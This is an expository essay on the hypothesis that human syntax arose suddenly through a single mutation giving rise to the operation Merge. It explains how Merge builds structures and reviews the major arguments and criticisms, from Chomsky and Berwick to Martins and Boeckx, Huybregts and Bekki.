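# The single-mutation hypothesis of Merge and the sudden origin of human syntax

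## What the hypothesis claims and how it arose

The single-mutation hypothesis is that human language began when a chance genetic change gave one person in Africa a simple mental operation called Merge, probably between 100,000 and 70,000 years ago. On this account, the grammar of every language is based on that one operation. The person's descendants inherited it, and it spread until every living human had it.

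The linguist Noam Chomsky, the hypothesis's best-known advocate, explained it most plainly in conversations of 2004 and 2009 with James McGilvray of McGill University, parts of which appear in The Marginalian's *We Got Merge*. Chomsky pointed out that mutations happen to individuals, not groups. Our ancestors were then a very small breeding group "in some corner of Africa", he said, and among them "some small mutation took place, leading to the great leap forward". He concluded that "it had to have happened in a single person". Chomsky thinks language set off the "great leap forward", a phrase he elsewhere credits to Jared Diamond, which refers to the apparent burst of art, ornament and invention late in the human archaeological record.

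### Terms from linguistics and biology

Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and sentences. Sentences are hierarchical, meaning that words form groups, those groups form larger groups, and the meaning depends on the grouping. "Old men and women" has two readings because "old" can apply to "men" alone or to "men and women" together. Recursion means applying an operation to its own output, without a fixed limit. Merge is recursive because it combines two items into a set, which it can then combine with something else. This allows a finite vocabulary to yield an unlimited number of sentences.

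A mutation is a change in DNA. Children can inherit it if it occurs in an egg or sperm cell. Natural selection occurs when a variant becomes more common because its bearers leave more offspring than others do. A mutation has reached fixation once every member of a population carries it. Many useful mutations never reach fixation, since the first bearer may die childless for unrelated reasons.

Biologists call a mutation with a very large effect on the organism a macro-mutation. Chomsky calls the supposed event a "minor mutation", referring to the change in the genome or the brain, while his critics call it a "macro-mutation", referring to the result. The terms are compatible, and Chomsky told MIT News that he and his co-author had in mind "a very small change which had large effects".

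### From protolanguage to *Why Only Us*

The idea that syntax appeared all at once is older than the idea of Merge. Derek Bickerton, a linguist who worked on creole languages, argued in *Language and Species* (1990) that our ancestors had long used a protolanguage. They strung words together with little or no grammar, much as adults do when they share no language and improvise a pidgin. He argued that full syntax then developed from protolanguage in a single step. This was a smaller change than the one Chomsky proposed, because Bickerton's protolanguage speakers could already talk in a limited way. Such accounts were familiar enough by 1994 for Steven Pinker, who held that language evolved by ordinary natural selection, to parody them in *The Language Instinct*. He imagined scholars of the elephant's trunk who insist that it appeared suddenly in the offspring of a trunkless ancestor, through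 a dramatic mutation.

Archaeology provided a date for the hypothesis and a reason to propose it. From the 1990s Richard Klein argued that people with modern skeletons had behaved much like their predecessors until about 50,000 years ago, when a mutation affecting the brain made modern behavior possible. His theory concerned behavior in general, with language as the most likely thing for the mutation to have changed. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, connect the later Chomskyan account to this view of a sudden cognitive revolution.

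Chomsky's own theory had long been a poor fit for a sudden origin. The grammars that he and his colleagues wrote in earlier decades were very complex, and he and Robert Berwick, a computer scientist at MIT, later conceded that such grammars "could not possibly be evolvable" (quoted in Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace, 2017, *A review of Robert C. Berwick and Noam Chomsky's Why Only Us*). Minimalism, Chomsky's research program since the early 1990s, tries to reduce innate grammar to as little as possible, which also leaves less for an evolutionary account to explain.

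In a much-cited 2002 article in *Science*, Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch separated the language faculty in a broad sense, which includes the systems for sound, movement and concepts, from the faculty in a narrow sense, which "only includes recursion" and is the only part unique to humans. Cedric Boeckx, reviewing the later book for Inference (2017), recalls that the three offered this as a working definition and wrote "we leave these questions open". He complains that by 2016 the possibility was being treated as the only option. This seems fair as intellectual history, since the narrow definition began as a way to divide up research and became a statement of what evolution had to produce.

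In *Three Factors in Language Design*, Chomsky (2005) took up the paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall's view that the invention of language released the rest of the human capacity, and attributed this leap to "some genetic event that rewired the brain". Berwick and Chomsky (2010) repeated the outline in *The Biolinguistic Program*, referring to a small group in East Africa "of whom we are all descendants".

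Tattersall joined them and the neurobiologist Johan Bolhuis in writing a short essay that gave the idea a wide audience among biologists. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014) argued that nearly all the equipment for language was in place long before humans existed. Mammals in general may be able to hear the difference between *b* and *p*, for instance. They described the remaining addition as "relatively minor" and said it came in "a single, rapid, emergent event", but they did not mention a mutation. Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, took them to deny natural selection any role, which somewhat overstates their position. They denied that selection had built Merge by slowly modifying older systems, but they also wrote that Merge could have given its early possessors a large competitive advantage, and selection acts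 on such advantages.

Berwick and Chomsky's *Why Only Us* (2016), a collection of four loosely connected essays, is the fullest statement of the position and the one most critics address. They divide language into an internal system that builds structures, a conceptual system that supplies thought, and externalization, which converts those structures into speech or sign. Merge belongs to the internal system. In their account, it arose first as an instrument of thought, and externalization came later.

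### The chain of premises

Hauser, in *Berwick & Chomsky's Why only us (2016)*, a commentary on the book by Chomsky's former co-author, lists five things that a reader has to accept. With the matter of time made explicit, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Merge is the core of language.
2. Only modern humans have it.
3. It cannot be partly present.
4. The time in which it could have arisen was short.
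5. So one small change produced it.

The argument for a sudden origin relies on treating Merge as the core of language. If language is Merge, then an account of Merge is an account of language, and Merge is simple. But Merge needs something to combine, and its products have to connect with thought and speech. Hauser objects that if these connections are part of what is special about humans, it no longer follows that the whole could evolve quickly. Bolhuis and colleagues nearly concede this when they list three items as "the only thing lacking" before language: Merge, some way to externalize its results, and the word-like concepts it combines. Berwick and Chomsky call the origin of those concepts a mystery.

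Living animals provide good evidence for the claim that only modern humans have Merge. Hauser, who spent much of his career on animal cognition, finds nothing that looks remotely recursive in natural communication, laboratory experiments or the training of apes. The claim is harder to test for extinct relatives, because neither bones nor stone tools record grammar. Hauser thinks it would make little difference if Neanderthals turned out to have had Merge, since the date of its origin would move back. This would make little difference to the claim that Merge arose once and quickly, but it would matter more to the argument from time, because an origin before the two lineages split would remove the reason for confining the event to the last 200,000 years. In a review of the book for the journal *Language*, Progovac observes that Berwick and Chomsky, who once ruled out Neanderthal language, now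 treat it as an open question.

The claim that Merge cannot be partly present rests on the nature of recursion. A creature limited to seven-word sentences would need the same recursive procedure to produce sentences of unlimited length as a creature with no sentences at all. Berwick and Chomsky therefore see no use for a halfway stage and write that "there is no room in this picture for any precursors to language". Their argument also excludes Bickerton's protolanguage.

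The short time comes from two limits. Any healthy child can learn any language, whatever the child's ancestry, and Berwick and Chomsky, replying to Boeckx in Inference's *The Siege of Paris*, stress that there are "no known group differences" in the faculty. They infer that it was complete before human populations spread out of Africa and lost contact, which sets the later limit. The first objects that look symbolic, such as shell beads and engraved plaques from African sites, set the earlier one. Bolhuis and colleagues date these to about 100,000 years ago at the earliest. The evidence for both limits is contested, especially the beads, because an ornament is at best an indirect sign of grammar.

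The linguist Norbert Hornstein, who introduced Hauser's commentary on his blog, concludes from all of this that "something simple occurred" which, combined with our ancestors' other mental powers, allowed language to emerge. This is a weaker claim than that one mutation occurred in one person. The stronger claim requires a further premise, either that a single mental operation corresponds to a single genetic change or that there was too little time for more than one relevant mutation to arise and reach fixation. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, attribute both ideas to Berwick and Chomsky and concentrate on the first. De Boer and colleagues target the second.

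The hypothesis also requires that Merge benefited its first bearer even though no one else had it. Chomsky has called this person Prometheus, and *The Economist* mocked the idea by asking, "Whom did Prometheus talk to?", a question Tattersall repeats in his review of the book for *The New York Review of Books*. Berwick and Chomsky answer that Merge improved the bearer's own planning and inference, so natural selection could favor it like any other internal trait. The single-mutation hypothesis therefore depends on the claim that language serves thought first and communication second, although Hauser's list leaves that claim out.

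### Versions of the claim

Chomsky and his co-authors have described the event in different words and given it different dates.

| Statement | When Merge or language arose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Marginalian, interviews of 2004 and 2009 | 100,000 to 60,000 years ago | "some small mutation" in "a single person" |
| Chomsky, 2005 | perhaps a little over 50,000 years ago | "some genetic event that rewired the brain" |
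| Berwick and Chomsky, 2010 | 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | a "sudden and dramatic transformation" |
| Bolhuis and colleagues, 2014 | 100,000 to 70,000 years ago | "a single, rapid, emergent event" |
| *Why Only Us*, 2016 | 200,000 to 60,000 years ago, probably about 80,000 | "a minor mutation"; "some small rewiring of the brain" |

Progovac points out that the proposed date moved from a little over 50,000 years ago in 2005 to as much as 200,000 in the book, and she reads this as an unacknowledged softening of the position. Accounts of the location also differ. Boeckx quotes the book as pointing to southern Africa, while Tattersall's review places the event in East Africa. In 2010 Berwick and Chomsky wrote that the actual dates "do not matter much for our purposes". They are right as far as the claim that Merge came whole is concerned, but the claim that there was no time for more than one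 mutation depends heavily on the length of the window, which is almost three times as long in the book as in the 2010 chapter.

"Mutation" and "rewiring" also mean different things. A mutation alters DNA, and a rewiring alters connections between brain cells. A mutation could cause a rewiring, and *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025) presents the view this way, saying that Merge "can be" the result of such an event. But one change in the wiring might also result from several mutations accumulated over a long period. The sudden event might even have required no new mutation. Tattersall, a co-author of the 2014 essay, supposes that the biological capacity for language arose with the modern skeleton about 200,000 years ago and then went unused. He suggests a behavioral trigger, in which children in some isolated African group began to name things and the habit spread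 among people whose brains were ready for it. He still calls Berwick and Chomsky's explanation the most plausible available. Nóbrega and Miyagawa (2015), in *The precedence of syntax in the rapid emergence of human language*, defend another rapid origin, in which Merge joined two older systems, one for expression, as in birdsong, and one for word-like units, as perhaps in primate calls.

The single-mutation hypothesis holds that one genetic mutation in one individual gave rise to Merge. A weaker claim, here called the single-step claim, holds only that Merge appeared whole, however many biological changes led up to it. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace, Martins and Boeckx, and de Boer and colleagues all read *Why Only Us* as proposing the single-mutation hypothesis. Berwick and Chomsky (2019) defended the single-step claim in *All or nothing*, their reply to Martins and Boeckx. They wrote that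 Merge "appeared in a single step" but that many evolutionary steps came before it, and they agreed that one cannot in general infer the number of such steps from an operation's formal simplicity.

The critics have grounds for attributing the single-mutation hypothesis to Chomsky. He said "a single person", and the phrase "minor mutation" is in the book. But the passage from the book that Martins and Boeckx quote as evidence begins with the words "A plausible speculation", and it refers to rewiring. The fairest reading is probably that Chomsky believes the single-mutation hypothesis, or did when he gave the interviews, but that the arguments he and Berwick set out in detail are mostly for the single-step claim. Others have been similarly cautious in moving from a single step to a single mutation. The biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Martins and Boeckx quote, calls recursion "an all or nothing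 software trick" and then says only that its origin in a single macro-mutation is "not totally implausible".

Evidence can therefore affect the two claims differently. A calculation showing that one very large mutation is unlikely counts against the single-mutation hypothesis but not against the single-step claim. Convincing evidence that one of our ancestors had a grammar partway between bare strings of words and full Merge would refute both.

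## How Merge builds sentences

Merge takes two linguistic items, α and β, and forms the unordered set {α, β}. Each item can be a word or a set that Merge formed earlier, and neither changes when it enters the new set. Martins and Boeckx illustrate the operation with the phrase "bought the book". Merge first combines "the" and "book":

{the, book}

It then combines the result with "bought":

{bought, {the, book}}

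In this structure "the book" is a unit and "bought the" is not. English speakers group the words the same way, since they can replace "the book" with "it" but have no pronoun for "bought the". Merging this structure with a subject gives {Mary, {bought, {the, book}}}. Linguists often draw these sets as trees, with a branching point for each set and a word at the end of each branch.

Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick (2023), in *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge*, argue that Merge has to combine exactly two items at a time. If it always took three, one step would produce a three-word phrase, two steps a five-word phrase, and no number of steps would produce a two-word sentence such as "it rains". A larger Merge would also lose ambiguities. "I saw someone with a telescope" has two readings because its parts can group in two ways, and an operation that combined all the parts at once would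 give both readings the same structure. A three-way Merge would also generate nonsense such as "peanuts monkeys children will throw", because it could move two objects to the front together. Marcolli and her co-authors acknowledge that a language with both a two-way and a three-way Merge could produce "it rains", but it would still generate the nonsense.

### Internal Merge and silent copies

All the steps so far are cases of External Merge, which combines two separate items. Internal Merge combines a structure with an item already inside it. Berwick and Chomsky give the example "where are you going", which takes five steps:

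1. External Merge combines "going" and "where": {going, where}
2. External Merge adds "are": {are, {going, where}}
3. External Merge adds "you": {you, {are, {going, where}}}
4. Internal Merge combines this structure with the "are" inside it: {are, {you, {are, {going, where}}}}
5. Internal Merge does the same with "where": {where, {are, {you, {are, {going, where}}}}}

The finished structure contains "are" twice and "where" twice. Speakers pronounce only the higher occurrence of each, and linguists call the lower one a silent copy. The silent copy of "where" sits next to "going", which is why listeners understand "where" as the destination. In a surprised reply such as "You're going *where*?", English speakers pronounce "where" in that lower position.

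Linguists call it displacement when people pronounce a word in one place and interpret it in another. Chomsky's earlier theories used a separate operation to move words around. Berwick and Chomsky argue that Merge makes this operation unnecessary, because its definition doesn't specify whether the two items it combines are separate or one is inside the other. Both kinds of Merge should therefore come with the basic operation, although Martins and Boeckx think they could have evolved at different times. Internal Merge is also very common, and on standard textbook analyses it occurs even in simple sentences like "Several men are sick".

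### Why the sets have no word order

The members of a set have no order, so {the, book} and {book, the} are the same set. Likewise, {bought, {the, book}} doesn't determine that an English speaker says "bought" first. Proponents attribute this order to externalization.

One reason is that languages seem to differ much more in word order than in grouping. Japanese speakers put the verb after its object and English speakers put it before, but both could start from the same set. *Old and New Minimalism* (2023) describes word order as a later step that depends on the settings of the particular language. Another reason is that a speaker must produce words one after another, whereas a structure in the mind doesn't have that limit.

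The main evidence comes from rules that depend on structure, not word position. In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky compare two sentences. "Birds that fly instinctively swim" is ambiguous, because "instinctively" can describe the flying or the swimming. "Instinctively, birds that fly swim" has only the second meaning. English speakers link the adverb to "swim", the main verb, even though "fly" is nearer in the word order, because "fly" is deeper in the structure, inside the subject.

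Questions work the same way. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front: "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child who had heard only short sentences might guess that the rule is to move the first "is", which would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?" Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested this in 1987 by prompting thirty children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made many mistakes, but none of this kind.

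This is strong evidence that speakers use hierarchical structure, but weaker evidence that syntax contains no word order at all. A grammar could give each phrase both a grouping and an order, as Chomsky's phrase-structure rules did in the 1950s, and still have rules that refer only to the grouping. Some rules do depend on position. English speakers say "an apple" but "a red apple" because the choice of article depends on the next sound. Proponents reasonably place this rule in externalization, but the claim that syntactic rules never refer to position then holds partly because of where they draw the boundary between syntax and externalization.

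### How many structures Merge can build

Merge can group three distinct words in three ways: {a, {b, c}}, {b, {a, c}} and {c, {a, b}}. Each grouping of four words can be formed by merging the fourth word with one part of one of these. Each grouping of three words has five parts (the three words, the inner set and the whole), so four words have 3 × 5 = 15 groupings.

The same reasoning works for any number of words. A grouping of n − 1 words contains n − 1 words and n − 2 sets, so a new word can join it in 2n − 3 places. The number of groupings of n words is then

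1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3),

which mathematicians write as (2n − 3)!!. Five words have 105 groupings and ten words have 34,459,425. This count uses each word once and leaves out Internal Merge, which can add further copies without limit.

Externalization then puts the words in order. A grouping of ten words contains nine sets, and a speaker can pronounce the two members of each set in either order, so each grouping allows 2⁹ = 512 word orders that keep its units together.

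Most of the groupings Merge can form are useless. As Chomsky now defines it, Merge forms both {bought, {the, book}}, which is a good English phrase, and {book, {bought, the}}, which is not a phrase in English or, presumably, in any other language. Merge accounts well for the unlimited supply of structures, but something else has to separate the useful ones from the rest.

### What Merge leaves unexplained

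Merge does not explain the words it combines or the concepts they express. "Book" can refer to a physical object or to the text printed in it, and "bought" requires a buyer and a thing bought. Such facts belong to the words themselves, and they rule out many bad combinations.

Merge also leaves phrases without labels. {bought, {the, book}} behaves as a verb phrase because its most important word, or head, is the verb "bought". But a set has no most important member. In 1995 Chomsky had Merge attach a label to each set it formed, and he later left labeling to a separate procedure. Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky (2023), in *Syntax-semantics interface*, add a "head function", which picks out one word as the head of each set. They note that many such functions are possible and that not all match the real heads. Even {bought, {the, book}} allows four head functions: either "the" or "book" can be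 the head of the inner set, and then either that word or "bought" can be the head of the whole.

Merge alone also does not explain agreement. English speakers say "the book is" but "the books are", and many languages require far more matching of gender, number and case. Putting two items in a set does not make their forms match, so minimalists usually add a separate operation called Agree.

Finally, speakers have to connect the sets to sound and meaning. Marcolli and colleagues treat these as two largely separate channels, one to externalization and the other to thought. They concede that theories of meaning are less satisfactory than theories of syntax. They also propose that meaning has no computational process of its own, because syntax can supply its structure. On this view, they write, "semantics is not really a part of language itself".

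Steven Pinker and the linguist Ray Jackendoff made these gaps the center of their objection in *The Faculty of Language* (2005), a response to the 2002 article by Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch. They argued that treating recursion as the only thing special to human language ignores most of what linguists study, including sound systems, word formation, case, agreement and many properties of words. Even within syntax, they counted four devices for showing how words relate: grouping into phrases, word order, agreement and case. Merge provides only the grouping. They concluded that language is a complex adaptation for communication that evolved piece by piece.

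Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied in the same year that Pinker and Jackendoff had blurred the distinction between the narrow and the broad language faculty. They said their hypothesis concerned only the narrow faculty, so listing other features of language did not refute it. They added that very little in their article had depended on Minimalism. Chomsky and Berwick have since argued more specifically that agreement, word formation and most other differences between languages belong to externalization. They have suggested that externalization may have required no genetic change, because people could have used abilities they already had to work out how to express their thoughts.

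The 2005 reply is right about what the hypothesis covered, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Anything outside the narrow faculty should also exist in other animals or in other human abilities, and no other animal is known to have case or agreement. Chomsky and Berwick offer the later answer as a possibility, and it needs evidence that existing abilities were enough. Pinker and Jackendoff's objection therefore does little to weaken Merge as an account of how phrases group, but it considerably weakens the inference from "Merge arose suddenly" to "language arose suddenly".

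### The workspace and its restrictions

Forming a set is about as simple as an operation can be, but to build a sentence, a speaker also has to keep some parts available while assembling others. In "the boy bought the book", both {the, boy} and {bought, {the, book}} must exist before Merge can combine them. In Chomsky's recent theory, Merge therefore acts on a workspace, the collection of all the words and structures under construction. *Merge on workspaces as Hopf algebra Markov chain* (2025) dates the current formulation, "free symmetric Merge", to about 2013 and describes it as subject to optimality constraints.

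The 2023 paper on the mathematical structure of Merge states the full operation in terms of a Hopf algebra. This is a mathematical structure, also used in quantum field theory, with one operation for combining things and another, the coproduct, for taking them apart. Marcolli and colleagues define Merge as

M = ⊔ ∘ (B ⊗ id) ∘ δ ∘ Δ,

which applies its parts from right to left:

1. Δ, the coproduct, lists every way of taking parts out of the workspace and pairs each with what remains.
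2. δ keeps only the cases in which the extracted parts are the two chosen items.
3. B joins those two items into a set, while id leaves the remainder alone.
4. ⊔ puts the new set back in the workspace with the remainder.

Only the operator B forms sets. External Merge needs little else, but Internal Merge must first take an item out of a larger structure. Marcolli and colleagues write in their paper on meaning that Internal Merge "requires an additional coproduct operation", and *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces* (2025) draws the same distinction. This weakens the claim that displacement requires nothing beyond set formation. Marcolli and colleagues can answer that one formula now covers both kinds of Merge. Internal Merge applies it twice, once to take the item out by merging it with an empty structure and once to merge it with what remains. The theory has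 fewer operations than its predecessors, but each application of Merge is more complex.

The formula also permits combinations that linguists do not want. In Sideward Merge, an item leaves one structure and joins another. In Countercyclic Merge, two items from inside the same structure form a new set. Marcolli and colleagues exclude both with Minimal Search, a principle that favors items near the top of a structure. They give an extracted item the weight ε^d, where d is its distance from the top, and the rest of the structure the weight ε^(−d). The weights multiply when Merge combines the pieces, and then ε shrinks to zero. External Merge survives because whole structures have d = 0, and Internal Merge survives because the weights of an item and its own remainder cancel. The unwanted combinations vanish because they keep a positive power of ε.

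This works, but Internal Merge is kept only because the remainder has a negative weight, which looks chosen for that purpose. Marcolli and colleagues say openly that they aim to restate in algebra a restriction linguists already used. They also tried to exclude the unwanted forms by limiting how the number of structures and available parts can change, but in their preferred version of the algebra, no single limit of this kind excludes all of them.

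Bekki (2026), in *Does Merge Form a Hopf Algebra?*, examines the fuller version in the book that Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick published in 2025. One of his criticisms is that the coproduct used for Merge fails a mathematical requirement. In a Hopf algebra, taking a structure apart in two stages must give the same results however one groups the stages. But for {α, {β, γ}}, the separation into β, γ and α appears twice under one grouping and once under the other. The 2023 paper had presented the coproduct as meeting the requirement, but Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick acknowledge the mismatch in the book. Bekki reports that a modified coproduct by Xiao solves this problem, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against Merge itself.

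The silent copies are a more serious difficulty. When the algebra extracts "where" from {you, {are, {going, where}}}, it leaves {you, {are, going}}, with no copy next to "going". To restore the information needed for meaning, Marcolli and colleagues use a different coproduct, which leaves a marker in the empty position. Bekki replies that the marker can record what moved but cannot show which of several identical phrases it corresponds to. The two phrases in "The man met the man" can refer to different men, but "The man arrived", on Chomsky's analysis, has a silent copy of "the man" after the verb, and both must refer to the same man. An adequate theory has to distinguish copies from repetitions, and Bekki finds that none of the five coproducts he compares can always match a copy to its source. The problem predates the algebra, and Chomsky, whom Bekki quotes, has called the distinction "a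 long-standing and problematic issue that has been left in some obscurity".

Bekki also points out that the choice of which two items to merge comes from outside the formula. A complete account would therefore need set formation, a workspace, a way of extracting items, a preference for items near the top, a way of tracking copies and a way of choosing the two items.

Chomsky has a reply to part of this list. Since *Three Factors in Language Design*, he has attributed as much as possible to general principles of efficient computation, which would apply to any system of this kind and would need no dedicated genes. Minimal Search is his standard example. If he is right, set formation could still be the only part that required a genetic change. But a principle of efficiency cannot supply the memory that holds a workspace or the mechanism that searches it. Other animals have memory and can search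 it, so our ancestors may have had much of what was needed. Nobody has shown that these abilities could have handled nested sets without further changes to the brain.

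## The argument that Merge cannot come in halves

Even if Merge needs a workspace and a search procedure, Berwick and Chomsky think it had to appear whole, because its output has no upper limit. They write in *Why Only Us* that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield" (quoted by Martins and Boeckx). Berwick had made the same point in 1998, writing that one has "Merge in all its generative glory" or no combinatorial syntax at all (quoted in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*). Dawkins agrees, writing "There's no such thing as half-recursion" in his memoir *Brief Candle in the Dark* (2015).

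### From finite to infinite

"Infinite" here describes the set of possible sentences, since every actual sentence is finite. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (2012) gives the usual proof. If someone proposes a longest English sentence, putting "John thinks that" in front of it makes a longer one. Nobody has the memory or the lifespan to say more than a tiny part of this set, so linguists distinguish competence, the procedure in a speaker's head, from performance, what the speaker manages to do with it. *On recursion* (2014) compares competence to an abstract computer that calculates π. The computer cannot write out many digits if it has too little memory, but its procedure still determines all of them.

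The most rigorous version of the argument comes from Huybregts (2019), in *Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach*. He considers a very simple infinite language, whose sentences are a, aa, aaa and so on. Two rules generate it:

S → aS
S → a

The first rule adds an *a* and leaves an S to expand again, and the second ends the string. Huybregts uses nine rules to generate only the five shortest strings, because his grammar needs extra symbols to keep count. A limit therefore makes the grammar more complex, and he concludes that a finite grammar could not have been the simple ancestor of an infinite one. Making the finite grammar bigger would not help, because 999,999,999 is no closer to infinity than nine is. In *Unbounded Merge* (2019), a letter to the editors of *Inference*, the linguist Anna Maria Di Sciullo cites this argument as proof that language could not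 have evolved gradually.

The figure of nine partly reflects the kind of rule Huybregts allows. If a symbol can vanish, three rules are enough: S → aBBBB, B → a, and B → nothing. That is still more than two, but the bigger problem is that a limit doesn't have to be a rule. An eight-digit calculator needs no instruction against nine-digit numbers, because it has only eight places. Similarly, a creature could have Huybregts's two rules and still stop at five words because it ran out of memory.

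Huybregts argues that a recursive procedure can have a finite output. In Kayardild, an Australian language, rules for case endings restrict embedding to a single level, but he holds that its speakers have the same unlimited Merge as everyone else. He can therefore still maintain that the procedure is all or nothing. But his argument also allows for a gradual history of language. Ancestors with the whole procedure but poor memories would have produced short sentences, which could have become longer over thousands of generations as memory improved.

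Huybregts was replying to Piantadosi and Fedorenko, in *Infinitely productive language can arise from chance under communicative pressure*, who argue that a need for many different signals makes an infinite language more likely. Their theorem supposes that a language has to contain more than B sentences. The probability that such a language is infinite is then

P(infinite) / [P(infinite) + P(finite, but larger than B)].

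As B grows, fewer finite languages are large enough, so the second term in the denominator shrinks toward zero and the fraction approaches 1. Suppose that 1% of possible languages are infinite and that a fraction 1/B are finite but have more than B sentences. If communication requires more than 10 sentences, the probability of an infinite language is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. If it requires more than 1,000, the probability is 0.01/0.011, or about 91%.

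Huybregts objects that no number of finite additions adds up to infinity. That is true, but the theorem describes which languages remain possible once the small ones are ruled out, not how a language grows sentence by sentence, and the change to an infinite language could be a single jump. His stronger objection is that the theorem assumes creatures that can already run any algorithm, and the origin of that ability is a large part of what needs explaining.

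### Marr's three levels

Martins and Boeckx accept for the sake of argument that there is no half-recursion. They deny that this tells us how many biological changes produced it. Their objection relies on a distinction made by David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, between three ways to describe a system that processes information:

1. The computational level describes what the system computes and why.
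2. The algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses.
3. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can both add 27 and 15. They do the same thing at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, because the child carries a 1 between columns of decimal digits and the calculator typically works in binary. They have almost nothing in common at the implementational level.

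Merge is defined at the computational level as an operation that turns α and β into {α, β}. The definition doesn't specify how a brain does this or which cells are involved. Martins and Boeckx argue that Berwick and Chomsky assume Merge is as simple at the implementational level as it is in this definition, and so expect a single rewiring or a single mutation. This assumption is risky. Addition, for example, is easy to define and has no obvious halfway stage, but a machine that adds has many parts.

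Martins and Boeckx say the same reasoning would imply that counting and bipedalism each arose from a single mutation, since it is hard to imagine half-counting or half-walking on two legs. Bipedalism is the weaker comparison because its intermediate stages are easy to find, while Berwick and Chomsky can argue that recursion has none. Chimpanzees walk upright for short distances, and an animal can be better or worse at it.

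Counting is a better comparison because it too has no upper limit. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* cites the psychologist Susan Carey's view that counting develops from older abilities to keep track of small, finite quantities, and that language makes the transition possible. If Carey is right, children go from a finite ability to an unlimited one without any mutation. Defenders of Merge can reply that children make this transition only because language already gives them recursion. In that case, counting is still an example of an unlimited ability with limited precursors, but it doesn't explain where recursion first came from.

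Berwick and Chomsky's own illustration of a "slight rewiring" shows how much the number of changes can depend on the level of description. In *The Siege of Paris*, they described a simple electronic circuit that handles items in sequence, then altered its wiring to give it a push-down stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. They pointed out that a system needs such a stack to process hierarchical structures. Adding it is one change at the computational level. But in *A Slight Alteration*, a 2019 letter to *Inference*, Philip Pilkington, an analyst at an investment firm, counted ten alterations to each of the circuit's four boxes, for a total of forty, each of which had to be in the right place.

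Berwick and Chomsky replied that the circuit was only "a kind of existence proof", and that neural connections can grow in a more directed way than silicon. This fairly answers part of the complaint, because a change to one gene that guides growth could alter the same connection in many places, so forty new connections do not require forty mutations. But a single new connection might also depend on several genes. Counting physical changes therefore does not establish the number of mutations, and counting operations in a definition is even weaker evidence.

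Berwick and Chomsky have taken Marr into account. In their reply to Martins and Boeckx, they point out that a long chapter of *Why Only Us* discusses procedures the brain might use, including a parallel version of a standard parsing algorithm and one that relies on memory that finds items by their content. They complain, with some justification, that Martins and Boeckx propose no procedures of their own. But in *The Siege of Paris* they conceded that a "chasm" remains between the language ability, the algorithm and the neural implementation, as Pedro Tiago Martins reminded them in a letter to *Inference*. Without knowing which algorithm the brain uses, nobody can say how large a change was needed to produce it.

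### A two-step alternative

Martins and Boeckx sketch a history in which External Merge appeared first and Internal Merge later, to show that even Berwick and Chomsky's own method need not lead to a single mutation. They base it on the Chomsky hierarchy, a ranking of grammars that Chomsky began in the 1950s. Each class of grammar corresponds to a machine with a certain kind of memory and can produce patterns that the class below it cannot.

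| Grammar | Machine | Memory | A pattern it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state | A fixed number of internal states | *ab* repeated any number of times |
| Context-free | Pushdown | A push-down stack as well | n *a*'s, then n *b*'s |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded | Space in proportion to the input | n *a*'s, then n *b*'s, then n *c*'s |
| Unrestricted | Turing machine | Unlimited | Any pattern a computer program can generate |

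A finite-state machine cannot match the number of *a*'s to the number of *b*'s without limit. A machine with ten states can't distinguish all eleven counts from zero to ten, so two different counts must leave it in the same state. After that, it cannot require a different number of *b*'s for each count. A push-down stack solves the problem by storing one item for each *a* and removing one for each *b*.

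In the English sentence "The cat the dog chased escaped", "dog" goes with "chased", and that pair sits inside the pair "cat" and "escaped". Linguists call these nested dependencies. A stack handles them easily by storing "cat" and then "dog", releasing "dog" at "chased", and releasing "cat" at "escaped".

Swiss German also has crossing dependencies. "Mer Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche" is, word for word, "we Hans the house helped paint". "Hans" goes with "helped" and "the house" with "paint", so lines joining the pairs would cross. A stack can't match these pairs, because at "helped" the top item is "the house" instead of "Hans".

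Martins and Boeckx suggest that External Merge gave our ancestors nested dependencies, which took them beyond the finite-state patterns found in other species' communication. Internal Merge then made crossing dependencies possible, perhaps thousands of years later. Each step might have required its own macro-mutation, and perhaps only one of them is unique to modern humans. Martins and Boeckx say they are not claiming that it took exactly two steps. The scenario shows what Berwick and Chomsky's method could yield from different formal properties.

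### Berwick and Chomsky's reply

Berwick and Chomsky first answer that Merge on its own is simpler than either of its two forms. External Merge also requires the two items to be separate, and Internal Merge also requires one to be inside the other. The two-step history therefore begins with two more complicated operations and still needs a third step to reach the simple one. They say this history includes their own theory unchanged and adds assumptions that need strong justification. *Human language evolution* (2021) likewise treats Merge as one operation whose two modes linguists distinguish only for convenience.

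They are right about the definitions, but their claim is about the computational level, so it has the weakness that Martins and Boeckx pointed out. A brain might combine only separate items because it has no way to take a part out of a structure, and it would then need no rule against combining a structure with its own parts. The definition of its operation would be longer than that of Merge, but the brain would need less machinery, just as an eight-digit calculator needs less than one with more digits.

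Recent mathematical work on Merge complicates the claim further, because the general formula needs a cost function to favor External and Internal Merge over Sideward Merge. In *Extension Condition "violations" and Merge optimality constraints* (2025), the function penalizes extracting an item and deleting its lower copy, and External and Internal Merge both receive the lowest penalties. This supports the idea that the two belong together. But the cost function has to be added to set formation, and linguists have proposed several. According to *Hochschild Cocycle and Universality of Merge* (2026), it is still an open question which of them follows naturally from the algebra.

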